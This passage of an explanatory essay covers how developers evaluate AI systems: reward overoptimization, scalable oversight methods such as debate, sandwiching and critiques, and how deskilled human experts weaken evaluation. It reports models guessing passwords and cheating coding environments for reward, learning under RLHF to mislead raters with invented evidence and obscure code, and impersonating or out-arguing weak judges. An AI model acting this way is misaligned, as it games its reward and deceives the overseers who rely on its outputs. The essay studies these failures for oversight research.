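where *a* and *b* depend on the preference model and *d* measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is gone at twice that distance, after which the model is worse than when it started. The distance is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.9 for the best of 100. Doubling it would take the best of about five million candidates, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further than this kind of selection can. Larger preference models and more comparisons made the problem less severe. Because the standard was itself a model, the experiment shows how overoptimization develops but not how soon human raters would notice it.

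Bai and colleagues found that assistants they trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. People noticed this by reading the replies, and rewording the principles to discourage harshness seemed to help.

The same thing can happen when a program or a simulated task gives the reward. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. Attempts that guessed common passwords did better, so training rewarded guessing. In a separate test on tasks without this flaw in training, every Claude model tried to guess credentials every time. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded or allowed such tricks, and Anthropic removed these environments from future runs.

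Anthropic had tested new environments for weaknesses before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the tricks. A newer model may therefore exploit a reward that an older one could not. In coding environments, an AI judge estimated that about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes involved cheating that earned a reward, down from between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. At that rate, a run of a million episodes would still reward cheating about 600 times. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as models advance.

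The medical company should therefore have physicians label replies written after training, especially those with the highest scores. In the best-of-100 example, 300 random replies from the original model would contain about three bad ones, which might look like an acceptable error rate. If physicians instead checked ten of the replies sent to patients, the chance of finding no bad ones would be less than one in 10,000. This assumes physicians can recognize the bad replies, which gets harder if training has also taught the model to mislead people.

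### How much a constitution can anchor

Supporters of constitutions can argue that a few pages of principles are a better way to bring human judgment into training than a large set of labels. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and summarize their combined effect. People can read, debate and revise a constitution, and changing one sentence can alter millions of later judgments. The model doesn't need a definition of every term, since it has learned from human writing how people use words such as "harmful".

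The opposing view is that a written constitution is only as good an anchor as the model's reading of it. Sixteen sentences are too few to determine 182,831 comparisons, so most of the content of those judgments came from the feedback model. If the model interprets "avoid harm" as "send everyone with chest discomfort to the emergency room", it will apply that reading consistently, and inspecting the text will not reveal it. A longer constitution specifies more but gives the model more passages to interpret and weigh against each other.

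The 2022 experiments offer some support to each side. Using more principles had no clear effect on how harmless the revised replies were, which suggests the model relied largely on what it already knew about harm. Yet rewording the principles seemed to change the assistant's tone, so their wording had some influence. The researchers judged the change in tone only by reading examples.

Anthropic now tests adherence to its constitution directly. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the method, an AI investigator creates situations in 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The model's conduct is scored from −3 to +3. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did particularly well on adherence. Choosing situations where the text makes a difference is the right approach, but if an AI judge misreads a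 passage the same way as the model that ranked the training responses, a high score will only show that the model follows their shared misreading.

Human verdicts on the same situations would be better evidence. Without seeing any AI verdicts, the constitution's writers could decide what it requires in a few hundred difficult cases, including some drawn from the highest-scoring outputs after training. If the AI judge agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, there is good reason to let it apply the text to millions of similar cases. If the writers cannot agree, the text needs revision before anyone attributes disagreements to the judge's errors.

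Developers could also change one thing at a time. If removing or reversing a principle leaves the feedback model's verdicts the same, that principle does not determine them. If feedback models from several companies, given the same constitution, train assistants that behave alike in difficult cases, the constitution probably determines much of that behavior, though the models may all misread it in the same way. If the assistants behave differently, the choice of feedback model matters at least as much as the constitution, and people need to validate that model as carefully as they wrote the principles.

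## Evaluating work that experts cannot judge unaided

People can correct an AI judge's reading of a constitution only if they can tell which of two replies is better. Suppose the medical company's next model reads a patient's genome, twenty years of records and several hundred clinical trials, then recommends an unusual combination of three drugs. The company's physicians would need weeks to check the recommendation, and parts of the reasoning lie outside all their specialties, so they would be guessing if they had to pass or fail it in five minutes.

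Scalable oversight refers to methods for helping a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Nearly all the methods use AI models to help the judge, so the manager could again ask why anyone should believe those models. The methods are meant to let a judge learn from a model without trusting it, much as a juror can learn from two lawyers who are each trying to win.

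### Answers that mislead their raters

When people find work hard to judge, training a model on their approval can make their judgments worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, first demonstrated this under ordinary training. Their model answered questions about long passages and defended its answers, and a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes supplied the reward. After training, raters with three minutes per answer approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although it was hardly more often correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the preference model was instead trained on ratings of this specific kind of answer, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

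Raters also accepted more wrong computer programs after the models were trained. They had ten minutes and could run the code, but the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests a rater would try.

The models were small, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so the raters lacked time more than ability. That limits what the experiment can show about work beyond anyone's ability, but most companies' raters are short of time too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including paltering (misleading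 people with true statements).

This weakens human labels as an anchor. Suppose half of the company's recommendations are good both before and after training, and physicians always pass 90% of the good ones. If they pass 41% of the bad ones before training and 65% afterward, the overall pass rate rises from about 66% to about 78% even though the model hasn't improved. The usual statistical corrections can't remove this error because they treat the physicians' verdicts as the truth. Collecting more labels would make the estimated pass rate more precise, but it wouldn't remove the error either.

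The company could plant errors in some recommendations to measure how often its physicians miss them. But the planted errors would probably be easier to find than the model's own, because training on approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*).

### Sandwiching

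A method for judging work that nobody can judge is hard to test, because nobody can say whether its verdicts are right. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the method to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Afterwards, the experts grade the results.

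In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound advice from a model that has read a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense. Clinicians then check the advice. The non-experts are in the position clinicians will be in when models surpass them, except that someone can tell them whether they succeeded. The test therefore relies on human experts to judge the result, even though the method is meant for cases where no human expert can.

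Bowman and colleagues ran an early version, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, though each result came from only four people.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the success. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops working when people no longer know anything the model doesn't.

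Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, chosen so that a language model answered exactly three-quarters of them correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. Reading the model's arguments for both answers helped people on questions the model got wrong, though it did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and simple methods, so better methods might work better. Any such method should still have to beat always agreeing with the model, since someone who does that never catches its errors.

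### Critiques

A model can also help by pointing out possible flaws, so the judge only has to check whether each is real. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this in 2024. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), CriticGPT made individual people better reviewers, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, raised the judge's F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Almost all the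 benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the first condition makes sense. It also creates a problem for the medical company, which would need to know that its critic spots bad recommendations better than its physicians do, without knowing which recommendations are bad.

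The way an AI presents its help also affects how well people use it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on questions it had got wrong. A critic for the medical company should therefore direct physicians to a particular passage in a trial report and leave the verdict to them.

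If a critique is too hard to check, another model can criticize the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that each new level is easier to judge than the one below it, and reports experiments with people and AI models that support this. This is one of the few cases in which adding evaluators might help, but only if the critiques reach a level that a person can judge reliably.

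### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one side produced no improvement. This is good evidence that having an opposing adviser matters, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Combining the verdicts of small groups,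 and giving confident members more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (though that drop could be due to chance), and all three small open models got worse. A company that tested debate with human judges could not assume that it would work with a cheaper AI judge.

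Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early claim that might anchor the reader. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

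Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train models this way, on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against the solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed

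(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45, or 45%

of the gap. The more important benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers think that training with debate will normally lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. When the researchers weakened the judge, even a critic with a word limit invented quotations from the solutions, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

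### Breaking a task into parts

Task decomposition divides work into parts that experts may be able to check, then combines their verdicts. For example, physicians who cannot judge a whole drug recommendation might still be able to check whether one trial included patients with kidney disease.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least confident about into smaller parts, about nine per question on average. The model sent a fifth of the parts to people without special expertise, then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points on looking up facts, but fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because there were only 122 test questions across all the subjects.

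Decomposition did not help on three tests of detecting deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model divided it into questions about gardening, so nobody had to judge whether the AI's behavior was suspicious. The medical company could make the same mistake by checking each of the three drugs separately but not how they interact. If the stronger system decides how to divide the work, someone has to check the division as well as the parts.

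Bowkis and colleagues note that after an evaluation is split into parts, some parts will still require difficult judgments, such as how much a trial in young patients shows about old ones. Splitting the evaluation can still be worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

The other problem is combining uncertain verdicts, because separate checks can fail together. If three checks rely on the same false assumption about how the body breaks down the drugs, they can all miss a dangerous interaction, even though each part looks sound to the physician who checked it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method handles this shared uncertainty well.

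### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in 2023. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, to see whether the strong model would learn the task without learning all of the weaker model's mistakes. The weaker model represents people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The usual measure of success is

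performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. In Burns's experiments, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model comparable to GPT-2.

The student does well when the teacher's mistakes are irregular, because irregular mistakes are hard to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model may imitate its teacher's errors when they are easy to learn. If all the physicians hold the same outdated belief about a drug, their labels will contain that kind of error.

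Results also get worse when the distribution of cases shifts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the student then often did worse than its teachers. Its method learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, while *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which labels to trust.

In a 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude agents try to improve this kind of training. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an outside summary, human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But when Anthropic tried the best method in its production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents may have found a method that suited the particular models and data they used.

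### Using a method where nobody knows the answer

If a method leads non-experts to answers that experts confirm, supporters hope it will also lead experts to answers that nobody can confirm. That inference requires several assumptions:

| Assumption | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| The non-experts succeeded because of the method, not because they knew things the model didn't | Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests this was partly false in the first experiment |
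| The method catches more errors than deferring to the model would | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| It still works after training has rewarded the model for winning | Kenton and colleagues found that it can, in mathematics with an AI judge |
| It still works when the system is much stronger than the judge | Games between AI models |
| It works on questions without a clear-cut answer | Largely untested |
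| The experts who graded the test were right | The test takes this for granted |

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used four games, including debate, to study how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capabilities of the overseer and the system it supervises. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given difference in ability, but success in every game became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

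One response is to proceed in small steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels calculates how many steps give the best chance of success. Errors accumulate, as they do in any chain of judges. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps in a chain will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The assumption about questions without clear answers is harder to test. As with the transfer from checkable tasks, people cannot measure how well a method carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory to predict when success will transfer, since they do not yet have one, or get better at evaluating the difficult task directly. But scalable oversight was supposed to provide that better evaluation, so using it to validate itself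 would be circular.

A sandwiching test also carries over the experts' mistakes, including any that come from fading skills. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. If they had graded a sandwiching test, a method that led non-experts to believe in the aether would have passed.

The company can still base the inference on more evidence by running the same method with medical students, general practitioners and specialists, always on cases that more qualified people can grade. If the method helps specialists about as much as it helps students, the company can reasonably expect some benefit on cases slightly beyond the specialists' ability. If the benefit shrinks at each level, the company should expect little from the method on cases that specialists cannot judge unaided, where it is needed most.

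Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. The company could likewise have physicians use the method on recommendations that a clinical trial is about to settle, though this works only for questions that a trial can answer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using these methods in production, so real use can't yet provide the missing evidence.

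## Whether human expertise is thinning, and what that does to evaluation

An evaluation can become too hard for experts because the AI system has improved or because the experts have got worse. In five years the medical company's physicians may grade replies less accurately than they do now. Those who rely on AI every day may lose skills, and if AI takes over the routine work on which beginners learn, fewer people may acquire those skills. People call both problems deskilling, but researchers can detect the first by testing the same people before and after they start using AI, and the second by comparing people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

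### Bainbridge on automated plants

Both worries are older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

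The new automated plants depended on the skills of the operators watching them, who had once run such plants by hand. Bainbridge also reported a concern that these were skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have."

Watching a machine does little to maintain those skills. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. A classic way to enforce attention was to have operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A physician who reads 300 replies and finds almost nothing wrong is in a similar position. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review from three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

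### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four centers in Poland began using AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

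The study was observational, so something besides the AI may have changed. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors or different patients could have lowered the rate. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern. Much of the drop also came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some of the women's drop may be due to chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back.

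A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors did better with AI and showed no significant change once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

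The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, although the studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not fall, has the same problem. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

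*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence on what clinicians retain after using AI except the Polish study. Routine AI use plausibly weakens unaided work for as long as the use continues, but the six-point figure is too uncertain to plan around. The doctors in that study were searching a video image for growths. That task is closer to evaluation than running a chemical plant is, but the result doesn't establish that physicians who use AI in their practice become worse at grading written advice.

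### Learning a skill with AI at hand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on learning in which 52 programmers did two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. By Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

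The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill on the quiz closest to what an evaluator does. The programmers without AI probably did better because they had more practice fixing errors. They typically ran into three during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while those with AI typically ran into one.

People who used the assistant to understand Trio scored much higher than people who used it to finish the task. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as people who worked without AI. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who learn better may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

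The experiment lasted about an hour, tested participants immediately afterward, and gave them no reason to care about Trio beyond the session. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The result therefore concerns how people pick up one new tool. Applying it to the years it takes to become an expert assumes that learning accumulates in the same way over that time.

Some AI tools aim to teach instead of doing the work. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used such a tool gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with a plain AI assistant (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). The advantage over an AI told to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been chance. Because these comparisons are between AI tools, they don't show whether people would have learned more without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,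 Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had learned without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Still, AI that points out polyps during training may show a beginner what to look for, whereas an assistant that writes the whole program leaves the beginner little to practice on.

### The supply of new experts

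A profession's supply of experts also depends on how many beginners it hires. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford estimated from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Other economic changes may explain part of this decline, and job counts do not measure skill. Medicine may be better protected than programming because its licensing rules require years of supervised practice.

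Skill is hard to track. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that data on how people use AI mostly show them applying skills they already have, so they reveal little about whether people are forming new ones. A portfolio of finished work has become less informative for the same reason. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that learners can use the same AI tool in two different ways, so records of their practice can hide how much they can do alone. A company that picks labelers by their past work should therefore test them without AI.

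*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they had observed deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These figures reflect the leaders' impressions, not tests of workers' skills.

The economic argument for expecting a shortage of experts is stronger than the data. An employer pays to train a beginner, whom a competitor may later hire. Each employer can save money by giving the beginner's work to AI and hiring people trained elsewhere, but if they all do this, nobody gets trained. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) is named after this kind of problem, in which everyone draws on a shared resource and nobody has enough reason to renew it.

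Rising demand for experts could counteract any thinning of human expertise. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both drew on large groups of experts, which suggests that developers value expertise. Governments also want more auditors. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organizations that verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Nearly 30 countries supported a statement calling for independent evaluations.

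But hiring physicians who trained elsewhere uses up expertise without producing any, unless the pay attracts new people to the field. Having more auditors also doesn't guarantee franker audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both California laws, said that evaluators had told her they had to be careful what they said because they wanted AI companies to let them back in.

### A community that trains reviewers

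The community behind Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, has deliberately trained reviewers to read proposed additions, including the definitions, which a proof checker cannot vet. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, only 28 of whom can accept a contribution. Some contributors wait months before anyone looks at their work.

In the spring of 2026, volunteers held the first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp, four days in Stockholm meant to turn people who already knew Lean into proficient reviewers. Hannah and Rida attended as graduate students and wrote about it in *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*. Hannah had never reviewed for Mathlib and had doubted she had the skills to give useful feedback. Mathlib has also added editorial support, according to Lean Together's *The Mathlib Initiative*.

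This shows that a community can recruit reviewers from its junior members, although the organizers have not measured how well the participants review. Mathlib's shortage is unusual because it comes from rapid growth in interest in formal mathematics, which has brought in more newcomers than there are people able to check their work. Experts can therefore become scarce relative to the work that needs reviewing even as their number grows, and AI systems that write millions of lines of proof will widen the gap.

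### Whether overseeing AI wears down the overseer

Few studies look at the people who review AI output. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reports interviews with five software practitioners, one of whom co-wrote the paper. They said the expertise needed to supervise AI-written code was in short supply. Interviews like these can show what reviewers worry about, but not whether they are getting worse at reviewing.

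Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper draws on earlier research and adds no new data. Supervising an AI agent, they say, requires knowledge of the task, sustained attention and skepticism, and extended use of AI weakens all three. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

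They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next round of review even more superficial. This can happen without developers intending it, because they are rewarding approval when they want well-checked work.

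Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow as they happen. They also argue that AI is changing faster than people can adjust to it. Their argument is reasonable for agents, but it applies less to a physician who grades one finished response at a time.

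The larger weakness is that most of their evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked its work. The endoscopists had AI helping them look, and the writing studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who wrote with AI's help. A physician who reads a reply and records a verdict before seeing any AI's opinion is exercising the skill, so labeling this way may help preserve it, while clicking "approve" beneath an AI's verdict probably does not.

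### How many more labels weaker experts require

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new AI judge is 95% accurate or only as good as the old one, which is 85% accurate. It has physicians label one random sample of replies for each judge and compares the rates at which the judges agree with them. If a judge is right with probability *a* and the physicians with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

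agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

When physicians are right 90% of the time, the 95% judge agrees with them on 86% of replies and the 85% judge on 78%, so the ten-point difference between the judges shrinks to eight. When physicians are right 70% of the time, the judges agree with them on 68% and 64% of replies, a difference of four points.

The number of labels needed for each judge is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

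where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% significance level. For physicians who are right 90% of the time, this is 7.85 × 0.292 / 0.08², or about 360.

| Physicians are right | Agreement with the 95% judge | Agreement with the 85% judge | Labels per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 85% | 140 |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 360 |
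| 80% | 77% | 71% | 840 |
| 70% | 68% | 64% | 2,200 |
| 60% | 59% | 57% | 9,600 |

At five minutes a label, comparing the two judges takes 60 hours of work from physicians who are right 90% of the time, or about 370 hours from those who are right 70% of the time. The lower rows are plausible for hard material, since the specialists in DeepFact got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

Having three of the weaker physicians vote on each reply doesn't solve the problem. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. The company then needs about 960 replies per judge, but at three labels per reply that is about 2,900 labels, more than the 2,200 needed when one physician labels each reply.

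A better design has both judges grade the same replies and asks physicians only about those on which the judges differ. If the judges' errors are also independent of each other, they differ on 18.5% of replies. With the better physicians, the company needs about 220 replies and 40 labels, and with the weaker ones about 900 replies and 170 labels. The company learns which judge is better but not how good either is. Physicians never see the errors that both judges make, and AI judges usually share many.

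### How a decline can go unnoticed

The company will budget for more labels only if it knows its physicians have got worse. If it measures the judge only against those physicians, it can mistake their decline for something else or miss it.

Suppose the physicians' accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and the judge stays at 95%. Agreement drops from 86% to 68%, and the company will probably blame the judge. If it knows about the decline, it can solve the agreement formula for the judge's accuracy:

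*a* = (agreement + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1) = (0.68 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.95.

If it still assumes that the physicians are right 90% of the time, it estimates the judge's accuracy at 0.58 / 0.80, or 72.5%, and may replace an excellent judge.

The decline can also hide an improvement in the judge. If a new judge is 95% accurate instead of 85%, but the physicians' accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, agreement stays at 78% and the company concludes that nothing has changed.

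In the worst case, physicians start making the judge's mistakes. They might absorb the same outdated advice from the AI tools they use in their own practice, even if none of them consults AI while labeling. Suppose the judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 replies. At first the physicians are right on 90 of those 100 and on 810 of the other 900, so they agree with the judge on 10 + 810 = 820 replies. Later they are right on only 30 of the 100 and still on 810 of the 900, so they agree with the judge on 70 + 810 = 880. The judge's apparent accuracy has risen from 82% to 88% because the physicians' accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84%.

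A drop in agreement between physicians gives some warning that they are getting worse at judging replies. If their errors are independent, two physicians who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of replies, and two who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58%. But if they have all learned from the same AI, they may agree more as they get worse. To detect this decline, the company needs a standard independent of the current group of physicians.

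### Ways to keep the experts reliable

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly do the underlying task without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists rules that institutions use, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to record their own judgment each time before they consult it.

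The colonoscopy studies offer only weak evidence that unaided work preserves skill. The Norwegian results are consistent with people recovering once they stop using AI. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so if their skill really fell, a great deal of unaided practice did not prevent the decline. Bainbridge thought that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and an endoscopist who misses a polyp usually gets no feedback. The company's physicians should therefore find out afterward which replies they misjudged. The company may also have to supervise the unaided sessions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, despite more explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that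 people complied.

Hidden items with known answers test the labelers directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that labelers who miss too many should take a break, change tasks or retrain. If the company's physicians label 60 hidden items this year and 60 comparable ones in a later year, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with the same probability takes about 200 items each time. Huang and colleagues' hidden claims exposed errors that confident specialists did not suspect. As in tests of a judge, some items should be real mistakes rather than planted ones. Physicians should not lose pay over a few misses, or they may hunt for the test items instead of reading the replies.

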